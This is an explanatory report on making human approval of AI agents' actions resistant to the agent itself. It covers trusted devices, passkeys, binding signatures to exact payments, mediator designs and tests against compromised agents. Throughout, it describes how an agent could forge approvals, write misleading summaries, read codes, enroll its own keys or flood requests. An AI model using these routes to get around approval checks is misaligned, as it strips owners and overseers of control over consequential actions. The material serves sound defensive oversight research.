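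### Why no method works through the laptop alone

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no complete method is approval-binding if every message between the person and the service passes through a platform that the agent controls. The proof adapts an earlier result about communication between people and servers.

Suppose the bank had such a method. The agent could run a program that follows the owner's part of it:

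1. The bank sends its messages to the laptop, and the agent passes them to the program instead of the owner.
2. When the bank asks about a $2,000 payment, the agent gives the program the decision "yes".
3. The program computes the reply that the owner would have sent, and the agent forwards it to the bank.

The bank receives exactly the messages it would have received if the owner had approved. Completeness requires the bank to accept those messages, so it accepts them here too, although the owner never saw a request. The Confirm button had the same problem, with a likelihood ratio of 1, but this proof applies to any method the bank could invent, even if the owner could do cryptography in their head.

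The agent can compute the reply because the parties in the model start with no knowledge, and everything the owner later learns about the method arrives through the laptop, where the agent can read it. A real owner might already have a password. If the owner chose it while the agent controlled the laptop, the agent could have registered a different one with the bank. If the owner chose it earlier, the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the agent learns the password the first time the owner types it.

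A printed list of single-use codes, which NIST allows services to send by post, would last longer. The list is already a second channel, though, because it didn't come through the laptop. Its codes also aren't tied to specific payments, so when the owner types one to approve $200, the code doesn't prevent the laptop from submitting it with a different amount.

Many deployed systems use approval checks that depend on something the agent can reach. In experiments, Breckenridge and colleagues found that agents built on many current models could get past such checks.

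### Two conditions for a trusted device

A trusted device makes a secure method possible if, and only if, it meets a condition on each side:

- **Person and device:** the device can show the person something the agent can't read, or it can receive input from the person that the agent can't forge.
- **Device and service:** the service can send the device something the agent can't read, or the device can send the service something the agent can't forge.

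Both conditions are necessary. Without the first, the agent can read whatever the device displays and forge the person's answer. The agent can also imitate the device to the bank if the second condition isn't met. This second condition is easy to neglect because the person can't see it, but even an excellent screen and fingerprint sensor don't protect the payment if the bank can't distinguish the phone's messages from the agent's.

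Breckenridge and colleagues prove that the conditions are also sufficient by constructing a method for every case. In each method, the device holds a signing key, and its signature on the message serves as the proof. The device doesn't need a button that is safe from the agent.

Suppose the owner has a small device with a screen that the agent can't read, but all input to the device comes through the laptop. The device can send authentic messages to the bank. The $200 payment would then work as follows:

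1. At enrollment, the device creates a key pair and sends the bank the public key over the authentic channel.
2. The agent fills in the flour payment. The bank sends "Pay $200 to the flour supplier" to the device by way of the laptop.
3. The device picks a new code, say 481902, stores it with the payment and displays both.
4. The owner reads the screen and types the payment and the code into the laptop, which forwards them to the device.
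5. The device checks that they match its record, signs the payment and sends the signature to the bank through the laptop.
6. The bank checks the signature against the public key from enrollment and pays.

The agent handles every message after enrollment except the one on the device's screen. If it changes the amount to $2,000 in step 2, the owner sees $2,000 and doesn't type the code. If it changes the amount in step 4, the payment and code no longer match the device's record. It can't skip to step 5 because it doesn't have the signing key. Even if it could put a false request with its own code on the screen, typing that code would do nothing because the device has no record of it.

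The proof assumes that the agent can't guess a new code, which is only approximately true of a six-digit code. There are a million such codes, so an agent with five attempts per payment would guess correctly about once in 200,000 payments. With unlimited attempts, it would eventually succeed. A real device would need a limit on attempts, like the one NIST imposes on services.

### Displays, inputs and keys

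Breckenridge and colleagues derive a device's channel types from its display, input and key, and count only properties that the service can verify. The device's box doesn't list these types.

A display can also be private, meaning that the agent can't read it. A phone's display can be trusted but not private, because an agent with accessibility permission may be able to read a genuine approval screen but not alter it. In the example with the code, the display only had to be private.

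An input can be untrusted, or it can be either a trusted button that sends only a yes or a trusted keypad that can send the whole payment. A trusted button is enough if the display is also trusted.

There are twelve combinations of display and input, and nine of them meet the condition between person and device. The other three all have a display that the agent can read:

- If the display is untrusted and the agent can operate the input, the agent can imitate the owner completely.
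- If the display is untrusted and the input is a trusted button, the owner may approve a false description.
- If the display is trusted but the agent can operate the input, the owner sees the true payment and the agent can answer for them.

The device's key determines whether the device meets the condition on the service's side. Attestation proves to the bank that the key was created inside the device. Without attestation, the bank can't rule out that the agent created the key, so it learns nothing from the signature. Breckenridge and colleagues also ask whether the user can extract the key, such as by copying a list of recovery words from the device's screen. They call a key "encumbered" if the user cannot let the agent use it without the device.

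### When the user wants the agent to approve

The key has to be encumbered only for the strong guarantee, which must hold even if the person tries to delegate approvals to the agent. For that guarantee, the device must also have no settings that the person could change to let the agent read a private screen or answer a request on its own. The weak guarantee assumes that the person uses the device as intended and doesn't help the agent get around it. Attestation is then enough, because an owner who has written down the recovery words won't give them to the agent.

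People might delegate approvals because they are tired of them, or because they want to do something harmful and blame the agent. Suppose the bakery's bookkeeper must approve payments above $1,000 and lets the agent approve them during the bookkeeper's holiday. If the device offers only the weak guarantee, the bank can't distinguish these approvals from the bookkeeper's own. Under the strong guarantee, the bookkeeper can still approve a fraudulent payment but can't credibly claim that the agent hijacked the approval.

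An owner spending their own money mainly needs the weak guarantee, because they would be cheating only themselves. But Breckenridge and colleagues point out that language models can deceive people and steer them into revealing secrets. The strong guarantee can still help here, because the agent can't talk an owner into handing over a key that the owner can't export.

The strong guarantee also prevents some reasonable delegation. An owner who wants the agent to pay small bills on its own would have to arrange this with the bank, for example through a spending limit. This seems better than sharing a means of approval, since the bank's records would correctly show which payments the owner approved.

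Governments may care about the distinction too. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems, but according to Breckenridge and colleagues, it doesn't specify how to define or prove that oversight. Signatures with the strong guarantee could prove that a person approved an action, though not that they paid attention.

Neither guarantee identifies the person by itself. The bank has to link the device to its owner at enrollment, for instance in a session that the owner started before the agent gained control of the laptop. The owner could also lend the device to someone else, who could then approve actions unless every approval required a biometric check.

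### WebAuthn and security keys

WebAuthn is the standard behind passkeys, and many people already have a device that supports it. The current version, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), allows the authenticator to be either part of a laptop or phone or a separate device. The authenticator creates a different key pair for each account. Strictly, a passkey is a credential that the authenticator can find without the user first entering a username.

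When the user signs in, the website sends a fresh random value called a challenge. The browser combines the challenge with the site's address and hashes the result. The authenticator prompts the user for a gesture and signs the hash along with some data of its own. Because the signature covers the site's address, a signature made on an imitation of the bank's website can't be used to sign in to the real one.

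A test of user presence, typically a touch, shows only that somebody interacted with the authenticator. User verification requires a PIN or a biometric such as a fingerprint, and is meant to distinguish one user from another. W3C's definition of consent includes reading and understanding the prompt, but the authenticator can test only the gesture, such as a touch or PIN entry.

A bank could use WebAuthn to tie a signature to one payment by including the digest of "$200 to the flour supplier" in the challenge. According to the standard, the authenticator may show the prompt if it has a screen, and otherwise the browser shows it. But the authenticator receives only a hash, and nobody can recover the payment from it, so even an authenticator with a screen can't display the payment unless it receives the text another way.

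A security key, a small authenticator that plugs into the laptop or taps against it, fails Breckenridge and colleagues' test because it has no screen. Its signing key is attested and encumbered, and software can't imitate the touch, but the agent can display the $200 payment on the laptop while the security key signs a $2,000 one.

Companies nevertheless sell security keys for this purpose. *Yubico, IBM and Auth0 partner on human-in-the-loop agentic AI security* (Gliddon, 2026) describes an arrangement the three companies developed, in which an agent does routine work alone and a person approves high-risk actions with a YubiKey, Yubico's security key. Kaul, an IBM partner writing on Yubico's website, calls this cryptographically verified human approval. When Yubico released new firmware in July 2026, Tech Times wrote that touching the key could prove that a person had consciously authorized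 a specific action.

Touching the key is good evidence that a person was present, which a Confirm button on the laptop can't provide. If the key has no screen, the touch isn't enough to show that the person approved a specific action, and new firmware can't add a screen. It would be enough if a device outside the agent's reach both displayed the request and passed it to the key.

The first version of WebAuthn offered a partial solution. It included an optional extension that let an authenticator display a transaction's text, according to *Revised txAuthSimple extension* (Lindemann, 2024). The extension later disappeared from the standard, which Rusnak (2021) regretted because authenticators with screens already existed. As the maker of one such device understood it, browser companies had been unwilling to display a web page's text in the browser's own interface. The maker replied, in the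 discussion of *Improved version of extension for Transaction Confirmation*, that the browser only needed to pass the text to the device. Lindemann's proposal to restore a version of the extension closed in April 2025.

A separate feature called Secure Payment Confirmation lets the browser display payment details before the authenticator signs. This doesn't help against an agent that controls the browser.

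*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a different use of WebAuthn, in which the agent has its own signing keys and a separate program holds them in secure hardware. The person uses a passkey to sign a "mandate" that lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. When an action needs approval, the program sends a summary to the person's phone, and the person uses the passkey to sign a hash that covers only that action. Each request also indicates whether the agent is acting within its mandate or a person approved the specific action.

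The agent can't produce the passkey's signature, and the service can see whose authority it is relying on. However, the person still depends on the program for an accurate summary. Ganesan's analysis also excludes attackers with administrator or kernel access to a developer's machine, whom Breckenridge and colleagues' definition includes. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation, so only arguments support the claim that the design is secure.

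### Which devices qualify

Breckenridge and colleagues classified the following methods. "Neither" means that a method fails even with an honest user:

| Method | Main reason for the result | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text message or email | The agent may be able to read the code | Neither |
| Authenticator app that generates codes | The app doesn't display the payment | Neither |
| Push-approval app | The bank can't verify where the key came from | Neither |
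| World app | Software can imitate the tap that confirms | Neither |
| FIDO2 security key | The key has no screen | Neither |
| Bank card reader | The user can let the agent use the card | Weak |
| Wultra Talisman | It has its own screen, keypad and attested key | Strong |
| Ledger wallet with a suitable app | It has its own screen, trusted input and attested key | Strong |
| Countersign on a phone | The bank can verify the app and its key | Strong |

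An authenticator app calculates its codes from a stored secret and either the time or a counter. The service usually delivers the secret as a QR code on the laptop's screen, so an agent running during enrollment can obtain it too. Enrolling before installing the agent is safer because the agent then has to wait for the owner to type a code, but that code still isn't tied to a particular payment.

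Push-approval apps come closer. Breckenridge and colleagues examined Duo Mobile, which can display any action that a service sends. They assumed its strongest configuration, which requires a biometric for each approval and allows no fallback to text messages or passcodes. With those settings, the app's display and input meet the requirements. However, the laptop shows an activation code during enrollment, and an agent that reads the code could enroll its own key. Recent Android versions of the app appear to send attestation evidence, but Duo doesn't document checking it, and the bank doesn't receive it.

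A bank could get the strong guarantee on Android if it trusted Duo to check this evidence, display the right text and report honestly. The "neither" in the table refers only to what the bank can verify for itself. It may be reasonable for a small business to rely on an established security company, especially if the alternative is an emailed code.

The World app has a different purpose, which is to let people prove they are unique human beings after an iris scan. When a service uses it for approvals, the app displays a description that its proof doesn't cover, and the user confirms with an ordinary tap on the touchscreen. A draft specification would add a signed record of a biometric check. Breckenridge and colleagues think the app could then give the strong guarantee for actions the service had registered.

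With a bank card reader, the owner inserts a bank card, enters the PIN, the amount and the account number on the reader's keypad, and types the resulting code into the laptop. The card has no manufacturer's attestation, but the bank wrote the key into it and delivered it without using the laptop. If the owner is honest, this satisfies both conditions. The owner may also catch the agent's mistakes if they copy the account number from a paper invoice and not from the agent's screen. The guarantee is only weak, because an owner who wanted to delegate approval could leave the card in a reader connected to the laptop and give the agent the PIN.

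A hardware wallet is a small device that holds the keys to someone's cryptocurrency. Many have a screen and buttons, but standard ones can't prove to a service where a key came from. Ledger's wallets can, because they contain an attested key that never leaves the device. They still need an app that displays the payment and signs it with that key, and Ledger doesn't ship one.

The Wultra Talisman is a USB authenticator that banks and other organizations issue to their customers. It displays the action and signs only after the user enters a PIN on the device's own keypad. According to OneSpan's product page, the Digipass FX2 is a similar device that displays the amount, recipient and account number. Breckenridge and colleagues didn't classify the FX2, and the manufacturer's description isn't enough to determine whether it gives the strong guarantee.

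### Countersign

Breckenridge and colleagues built Countersign to show that ordinary phones can give the strong guarantee. At enrollment, the phone creates a signing key in its secure hardware and sends the public key to the bank with attestation evidence. For the flour payment, the app would display "Pay $200 to the flour supplier" and ask for a fingerprint. The phone would then sign exactly the text on the screen.

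The core code is about 1,000 lines for the service and 150 for each version of the app. The method worked from enrollment to approval in tests on a Pixel 7, an iPhone 16 Pro Max and a Ledger Flex, but these tests don't show that it withstands attack.

On Android, the bank can verify most of what it needs. It can use a certificate from Google to confirm that the signing key can't leave the secure hardware, that the right app created the key, and that each use requires a biometric. With every approval, the app also gets a new statement from Google that the app is genuine and the operating system is unmodified. The app blocks other programs from drawing over the approval screen. An agent on the phone might still be able to read the screen through accessibility tools, but it can't supply the fingerprint.

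Countersign could therefore protect a payment even if the agent ran on the same phone, as long as the operating system was intact. Kodathala and colleagues' experiments suggest that a separate device may add little in that case.

Countersign's main assumption on phones is that the operating system is intact, because the app and Android have to connect the fingerprint to the right payment. Android checks its system software only when the phone starts, so the bank might not learn of a later compromise. Android Protected Confirmation, which Google has discontinued, would have removed this dependence on the operating system.

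The iPhone version requires more trust from the bank. Apple's attestation shows that the app is genuine and that its attested key is in secure hardware, but not whether someone has jailbroken the phone (removed Apple's restrictions on its software). The bank also has to trust the app to require a biometric for each signature. Apple issues this attestation only once, so the bank gets no new evidence if someone compromises the phone after the owner enrolls.

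Countersign works on a Ledger without a phone. The agent can't run code on the Ledger, read its screen or press its buttons. To approve a payment, the owner presses both buttons on the Nano X or holds a finger on the touchscreen of the Flex or Stax. The owner has to trust less software than on a phone, but has to buy and carry another device.

In all versions, the owner can't recover a lost key, because a backup would let them copy the key and give it to an agent, which would reduce the guarantee to the weak one. An owner who breaks their phone can't approve the flour payment until they enroll another device.

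Passkeys often synchronize across a user's devices, which W3C's standard allows, so losing one phone doesn't lock the user out. But if the owner's passkey synchronizes to the laptop, someone can use it there as well as on the phone. The bank can check the authenticator's signed data to see whether a credential can synchronize, and refuse to accept it for payments if it can. Ganesan recommends that people who approve agents' actions use passkeys that stay on one device.

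The bank must also verify the owner's identity as strictly when enrolling a replacement phone as it did for the first one, perhaps by requiring a branch visit. If it accepted an emailed code instead, an attacker who controlled the agent could read the code and enroll their own phone.

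## How can an approval be tied to the exact action that runs?

Even if the bakery owner approves the flour payment on a phone that the agent can't touch, the bank might carry out a different payment. Binding prevents this by making an approval valid for only one exact action. Banks and cryptographers worked out how to do this long before AI agents, and the cryptography is fairly simple. Making sure that the owner reads a true description of the action is harder, especially if the agent writes the description.

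### What you see is what you sign

A person who signs a paper contract signs the sheet they have just read, whereas a digital signature covers a string of bits, and the signer sees only what a program displays from them. Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen discussed this difference in a 1998 article whose title, *WYSIWYS*, stands for "what you see is what you sign". The phrase now names the requirement that the display faithfully match the signed data.

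A signed document can change in appearance even if nobody tampers with the file. A word-processor document may contain a field that displays today's date or a price from another file, so a contract signed on Monday can look different on Friday. The signature remains valid because the document's bits haven't changed.

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, cites banking devices and hardware wallets as existing solutions to this problem. These devices display the transaction on a trusted component that receives the details directly, instead of in software that an attacker might control.

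### Dynamic linking in European payment law

Since September 2019, European law has required binding for many online payments. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which has the heading "Dynamic linking", sets four main requirements:

- The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code must be specific to that amount and payee.
- The code that the bank accepts must correspond to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
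- Any change to the amount or the payee must invalidate the code.

The bank must also protect the amount, the payee and the information on the payer's screen throughout the process. A code tied to a $200 payment to the flour supplier would fail if the agent changed the amount to $2,000. A code from an authenticator app, which isn't tied to any payment, would still work.

When the payer approves several payments together, the rule requires the code to be specific only to the total and the payees, not to each amount. Suppose the owner approves $200 for flour and $300 for eggs in one batch. Swapping the amounts would leave the total and the payees unchanged, so on a literal reading the code could remain valid. A bank can prevent this by computing the code from the payee and amount of every payment in the batch.

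This kind of rule suits payments because most of the risk is in two fields. If the agent were sending an email instead, the approval would have to cover the recipients, the attachments and every sentence, because any of them could matter.

### The $200 payment, step by step

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) specifies the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, which works for other actions as well as payments. An agent can request an action that needs a password or key without ever holding it. A separate program, the custodian, holds the password or key and acts only on the user's signed approval.

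For the flour payment, the bank can be the custodian. Suppose the owner's phone has a signing key that the agent can't use, and the bank has the matching public key. A version of the procedure would then work like this:

1. The agent proposes the payment. The bank writes it in a standard form and stores this record, which contains the account number, the amount, the currency and an expiry time. It also looks up the account holder's name instead of using the name that the agent typed.
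2. The bank sends the record to the phone with a new one-time number.
3. The phone displays the payment by filling in a fixed template from the record. It shows no text written by the agent.
4. The owner approves with a fingerprint. The phone computes the record's digest, combines it with the one-time number and signs the result.
5. The bank marks the number as used, checks the expiry time, computes the digest again from its stored record and checks the signature.
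6. The bank carries out the stored payment, without accepting any new details from the agent.

In Yu and colleagues' notation, slightly simplified, the phone signs

b = H(L ‖ r ‖ H(o)).

Here o is the record, r is the one-time number, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. L is a fixed label that stops a signature made for another purpose from counting as an approval. If anyone changes the account number, H(o) changes, so b changes and the signature no longer matches.

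Each part of the procedure prevents a different failure:

| Part of the procedure | Failure that it prevents |
|---|---|
| Standard form | Two programs interpret the same record differently |
| Display from the stored record | The owner approves a false description |
| Digest of the record | Someone changes the payment after the owner approves it |
| One-time number | The same approval releases a second payment |
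| Expiry time | Someone uses an approval long after the owner gave it |
| Signature with a key outside the agent's reach | The agent produces the approval itself |
| Running only the stored payment | The bank checks one payment and carries out another |

Yu and colleagues warn that if the standard form is ambiguous, binding can fail however strong the hash function is. For example, an American program might read "2.000" as two dollars and a German one as two thousand. Both would compute the same digest, so the signature would be valid for either amount. Writing the amount as a whole number of cents removes the ambiguity.

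UCP, a protocol for shopping through AI agents, requires RFC 8785, a published standard that fixes how to write numbers and how to order the fields.

The program that displays the action and the one that checks the approval must also compute the digest the same way. TYPO3's *ADR-132*, a design record for AI agents in an open-source system for managing websites, describes how one of the approval screens received no digest, so an approval given there could cover an action that the screen had never displayed. The developers put the calculation into one small service that both programs use, because two separate versions could become different over time, and the check would then compare different things without warning.

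If two copies of an approval arrive together and the bank checks both before marking their one-time number as used, it might pay twice. The bank therefore has to check and mark the number in a single step that nothing can interrupt. In SUDP, the custodian marks the number as used even if a later check fails, so an attacker can't keep trying with the same one.

Binding doesn't prevent every double payment, though. Suppose the bank pays the $200 but the laptop loses its connection before the confirmation arrives. The agent reports a failure and proposes the payment again, the owner approves it again, and the supplier receives $400. Both approvals are genuine, and each matches the payment it authorized.

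In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) reproduced a similar problem in the Machine Payments Protocol. A simple retry after a failed delivery led to a second payment, but retrying with the original credential did not. The bank can also prevent a second payment by storing the outcome under the original request and returning it when the agent tries again.

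### Genuine signers and a misleading screen

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. According to Bybit's statement, the company was moving funds from an offline ("cold") wallet to another of its wallets. The signing interface displayed the correct address, but the transaction being signed had different effects.

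The wallet required signatures from several people. The right people signed with their own keys, and the blockchain carried out the transaction they had signed, but they had not seen what it would actually do. Requiring several signers didn't help because, according to the company's chief executive, they all saw the same misleading interface.

The signatures were therefore good evidence of who had approved the transaction, but not of what they thought they were approving. A separate device with its own screen can solve this problem, but only if it shows the transaction in terms people can check. If it shows a digest or a long string of code, signers will probably rely on the more readable description on the computer's screen.

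### Consent Integrity

Weng adapts "what you see is what you sign" to AI agents under the name Consent Integrity. The design adds a mediator, a trusted program between the agent and the rest of the computer, which observes each action before it runs. Consent Integrity has four conditions:

1. **Truthful rendering:** the mediator writes the description from the action itself, not from anything the agent says about it.
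2. **Faithfulness:** the description includes all the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go, whether the action reads passwords and whether it deletes something permanently. This holds even if the agent has disguised the action.
3. **Trusted path:** the agent can't draw on the approval screen, cover it or answer it.
4. **Binding to execution:** no other action can run under the approval.

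Many current coding agents fail the condition of truthful rendering because the person approves a summary that the agent wrote. A hostile agent can write the same reassuring summary for a harmless action and a harmful one, so the summary is no better as evidence than a click on a button that the agent can press. Weng's design still displays the agent's explanation but labels it as untrusted.

In a test with 22 disguised harmful actions, a simulated approver who trusted the agent's summaries approved all 22. This was almost guaranteed, because the simulated attacker wrote the summaries. Weng's prototype explained 17 and flagged the other five as too risky or unclear to pass. Weng wrote both the prototype and the test cases, so the result is weak evidence of how the prototype would do elsewhere. Weng acknowledges this and reports that an earlier version also let nothing through on its own test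 set but missed common abuses.

Faithfulness is the hardest condition to meet. The bank knows what a payment is, so it can describe one accurately from a few fields. But a coding agent's actions reach the mediator as low-level instructions to the operating system, which may be disguised. Some start a compiled program whose effects nobody can reliably predict without running it.

Weng therefore proposes a weaker guarantee, which depends on the analyzer the mediator uses. The mediator must report every security-relevant fact that the analyzer can reliably extract. If the analyzer can't classify something, the mediator must mark it as uninspectable or high-risk. This is meant to prevent silent approval bypasses, in which a security-relevant action runs with neither a description of the relevant fact nor a warning. The mediator may show the message "I cannot fully explain this action", but it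 should never present a dangerous action as safe.

### The cost of flagging unreadable actions

Weng tested the prototype on two collections made by other people. The first documents ways to abuse ordinary programs. Weng produced 1,330 risky commands from it, and the prototype let 133 of them (10.0%) pass silently. The second has 28,798 examples of normal use, and the prototype marked 87.0% of them as uninspectable.

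Both figures result largely from the trust list, the programs that the prototype allows to run without a prompt if it finds nothing wrong. All 133 silent passes involved programs on the list. Removing programs from it would reduce silent passes but send even more ordinary work to the person for approval. Adding programs to reduce the prompts would create more opportunities for abuse. Better analysis can reduce silent passes somewhat, and one round of changes lowered them from 15.0% to 10.0%. But Weng concludes that a mediator that examines only the commands can't avoid this trade-off.

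The detailed results suggest that the type of prompt matters a great deal:

| Result | Risky commands | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt because the command is uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

Risky commands were about 3.4 times as likely as ordinary ones to trigger a prompt that named a danger, so such a prompt gives the person useful information. An "uninspectable" label was more common for ordinary commands than for risky ones, so in these collections it would be slight evidence that a command was harmless. A person who saw the label all day would probably learn to click through it.

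The comparison is rough because the collections cover different programs. The ordinary examples come from 6,503 tools, many of them obscure, while most people use a small number of tools repeatedly. A user with a suitable trust list would probably be prompted far less than 87.0% of the time. The 10.0% figure may also overstate the danger somewhat, because 85 of the 133 silent passes only wrote to temporary folders.

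The prototype also covers only part of the design. It analyzes actions, displays them and refuses to run a substitute for the approved one. Weng assumes that the trusted path exists and that the agent can't act without going through the mediator. If either assumption fails, even a perfect description of the action doesn't protect the person.

The trade-off is much milder for a service with a small set of well-defined actions. The bank can describe every payment it offers, so it doesn't need an "uninspectable" category. Where possible, it therefore makes sense for the service that carries out the action to ask for approval, rather than having the person approve clicks or commands on the laptop.

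### Who signs, and who writes the text?

In SUDP, the user's authenticator signs, and a trusted program on the user's side produces the text from the fields of the action. Yu and colleagues prove that the agent can't cause an unapproved action or obtain the secret, provided that the cryptography is sound and three further conditions hold:

- The record includes every field that could affect what the action does.
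- The user's program displays the record completely and accurately.
- The action depends only on the approved record and the protected secret, so the agent can't add anything afterwards.

Much of the protection depends on these conditions. If the trusted program is a browser the agent can access, the signature may be valid even though the user saw something different from what was signed. The user can also approve repeated use, for instance to let an agent read an inbox, and the approval then covers a type of action rather than a single one.

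The protocol added little delay in a test with a simulated authenticator and no person involved. A complete request took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for an ordinary one. Yu and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand and left computer-checked ones to future work.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) binds each approval to a specific purchase. Google announced AP2 in September 2025, and the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* reports that it was later donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. If the flour supplier used AP2, it would first sign a checkout, a record of the goods and the $200 price. The agent would then assemble two documents called mandates, one authorizing the purchase and the other the payment. Both contain the digest of the signed checkout, so neither is valid for another order.

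A trusted surface displays the mandates, authenticates the owner and signs. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires this surface to run on ordinary, predictable code without a language model. This is sensible because it stops a model from rewording the request. But the rule doesn't restrict who can click on the screen, so the surface also needs a check that the agent can't complete, such as a fingerprint scan.

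According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, the trusted surface can sign with the agent provider's key instead of the owner's. The supplier then relies on the provider's claim that the owner approved. That may be acceptable if the provider is reputable and keeps the key away from the agent, but it is weaker evidence than a signature that only the owner's device could make.

AP2 also has a mode for purchases made while the owner is away. The owner first approves limits, such as which merchants the agent may use, what it may buy and how much it may spend. The agent then signs the exact purchase with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check it against the limits. The owner never approves the exact purchase, so a hostile agent could still choose the worst option within the limits.

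AP2 forbids the agent from using the same limits for another purchase unless it has received a rejection of the previous one. This rule depends on the agent obeying it, but the agent is the one party that the protocol treats as a possible attacker. To guard against a hostile agent, the payment companies would have to keep their own record of which limits the agent had already used.

Jiang and colleagues examined AP2 and three other payment protocols with Tamarin, a program that checks mathematical models of protocols. Tamarin considers every order in which messages could arrive, including when an attacker can intercept, alter and repeat them. Across 86 cases, they reproduced 46 known or test problems and found 40 new inconsistencies, ten of them in AP2. For each one, they built a corrected model and proved that it had the missing property.

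Several of the new findings concern approvals that weren't fully tied to a specific action. AP2's software library confirmed that a payment mandate belonged to the final checkout only if the program using the library supplied the expected value. The library could also confuse two merchants if they had no stable identifiers. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, the record of a successful authentication didn't have to specify the merchant, the amount or the checkout. Dynamic linking addresses the same gap for bank payments.

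These findings show that signing each message correctly isn't enough. The signed messages also have to refer to the same purchase, and every program has to check that they do. The findings don't show that anyone could steal money from a working service, because the models represent the specifications at a certain date and real payment companies may perform additional checks.

In OpenID's Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard from 2021, the agent's software asks an authorization server for permission, and the server contacts the owner's phone. The software can include a short "binding message" that appears on both screens, which helps the owner match the request on the phone to the one on the laptop. Despite its name, this message doesn't bind the approval to a payment. The requesting software writes the message, so a hostile agent could probably choose the words.

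Rich authorization requests, a separate standard from 2023, let the software send the details of an action in structured fields, such as the amount and the payee's account for a payment. The server can use these fields to write the text that the owner sees on the phone. If the owner approves, the server issues a token, a credential that the software presents to the bank. The bank then has to check that the payment matches the fields that the owner approved.

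In the basic version, the owner doesn't sign the payment, so the bank relies on the server's report that the owner agreed. This matters little if the bank runs the server itself. Yu and colleagues are also concerned that this type of design leaves the token with the agent. Unless the bank accepts each token only once, the agent may be able to reuse it before it expires.

| Design | Who produces the text | Who signs | What the signature covers |
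|---|---|---|---|
| SUDP | The user's trusted program | The user's authenticator | The exact action and a one-time number |
| AP2 with the owner present | The trusted surface | The trusted surface, with the owner's or the provider's key | The exact checkout |
| AP2 with the owner away | The trusted surface | The trusted surface for the limits, and the agent for the purchase | The limits, and later the exact checkout |
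| CIBA with rich authorization requests | The authorization server, plus an optional message from the agent's software | The server, if it uses signed tokens | The fields that the server puts in the token |

### Records for a later dispute

The flour supplier and the bank may need to prove weeks later what the owner approved. AP2's mandates and receipts can serve as evidence, because anyone who has them can recompute the digests and check that they match. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the card-standards body EMVCo is developing something similar, a way for companies involved in a payment to find out what the customer authorized an agent to do.

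Microsoft's toolkit for governing AI agents can block a risky action or send it to a person for approval. *feat(audit): add arguments_hash, approver_did, policy_version to AuditEntry* (sunilp, 2026) describes a May 2026 change that lets the toolkit's audit log record a digest of the action's details, the approver's identity and the version of the rules in force. An investigator could use this record to discover that an action had changed after approval. The log entry alone wouldn't stop the changed action, because the program that carries it out would first have to compare the approved action's digest with that of the action it is about to run. The new fields are optional, so some logs may not contain them.

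Even a complete record of the action doesn't show what was on the owner's screen. Bernstein, another tool for managing agents, sends people approval cards and computes a digest of each card's contents, including certain markers, so nobody can later remove a marker without changing the digest. If Bybit's signers had received such cards from a trusted program, investigators could have compared the displayed transaction with the one that ran. But someone would have had to make that comparison before the transfer to prevent the theft.

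## How much protection do approval designs give when tested?

Two studies from autumn 2026 built approval systems and tested them against agents that tried to get unwanted actions approved. Kodathala and colleagues compared nine designs, and *The Verifiable Action Card* tested a prompt in the browser's own interface. In both, basing the approval prompt on the real action prevented most of the harm that a false description could cause. Simulated people or AI models made all the approval decisions, so the figures are better for comparing designs than for predicting how often a real person would be fooled.

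### Seven properties

Kodathala and colleagues expand their two-part test of an approval into seven properties:

| Property | What it means for the flour payment |
|---|---|
| Agent independence | The agent can't read, forge, give or reuse the owner's approval. |
| Effect binding | Approving $200 to the flour supplier can't release any other payment. |
| Freshness and single use | The approval expires, and it releases the payment at most once. |
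| Trusted rendering | Trusted code writes the request from the payment itself and labels any text from the agent as untrusted. Two different payments never look the same. |
| Non-repudiation | Anyone with the owner's public key can check that the owner's device signed this payment. |
| Scope integrity | A standing permission for similar payments covers only what the owner agreed to leave open. |
| Flood resistance | The agent can't get a yes just by asking many times. |

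They then built a system called Agent Step-Up (ASU) that is meant to have all seven. A gateway on a separate computer receives every consequential action the agent proposes and, following its policy, allows the action, refuses it or requires approval. If it requires approval, it sends a card directly to the owner's phone. A passkey on the phone signs the action's digest, and the gateway runs the action it has stored, whatever the agent sends afterwards.

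The owner can also tick "allow similar" to create a standing permission, which keeps recipients and account numbers fixed but lets the amount vary up to a limit. To limit repeated requests, the gateway keeps only one card open per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. The gateway took about 3.5 milliseconds to process a request and about as long to verify an approval, so computing time is not an obstacle.

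The researchers built ASU mainly as a standard of comparison, and most of its design is deliberately conventional. SUDP and Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents already tie approvals to exact actions, and the researchers don't claim that idea as their own.

### Nine designs and five simulated people

All nine designs run on the same gateway, so a difference in results should come from the property that a design lacks:

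| Design | What happens before the action runs | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | Policy allows the action | Everything |
| Chat confirmation | The person types yes in the agent's chat | Independence from the agent |
| Described card | The person approves the agent's description on a phone | Trusted rendering |
| Unbound approval | The person approves a whole session on a phone | Binding and single use |
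| One-time code | The person passes on a code | Binding and a verifiable record |
| Payee-and-amount card | The person sees and signs only these two fields | Part of the display |
| Same-machine card | The person confirms a trusted card on the agent's machine | A verifiable record, and independence if the machine is compromised |
| Full ASU | The person reads the whole card on a phone and signs | Nothing |
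| ASU without explanation | The same, but the card has no text from the agent | Nothing |

The researchers tested the designs in two ways. They wrote 28 scenarios in which a compromised agent works on a harmless task and also attempts something harmful, and ran 27,108 trials. They also used AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, to make 609 pairs, each combining an ordinary task with a malicious instruction. The pairs reuse only 26 malicious tasks, so the researchers widened their error margins to account for the repetition. In both tests, they counted an attack as successful only if the harmful action appeared in the simulated services' records.

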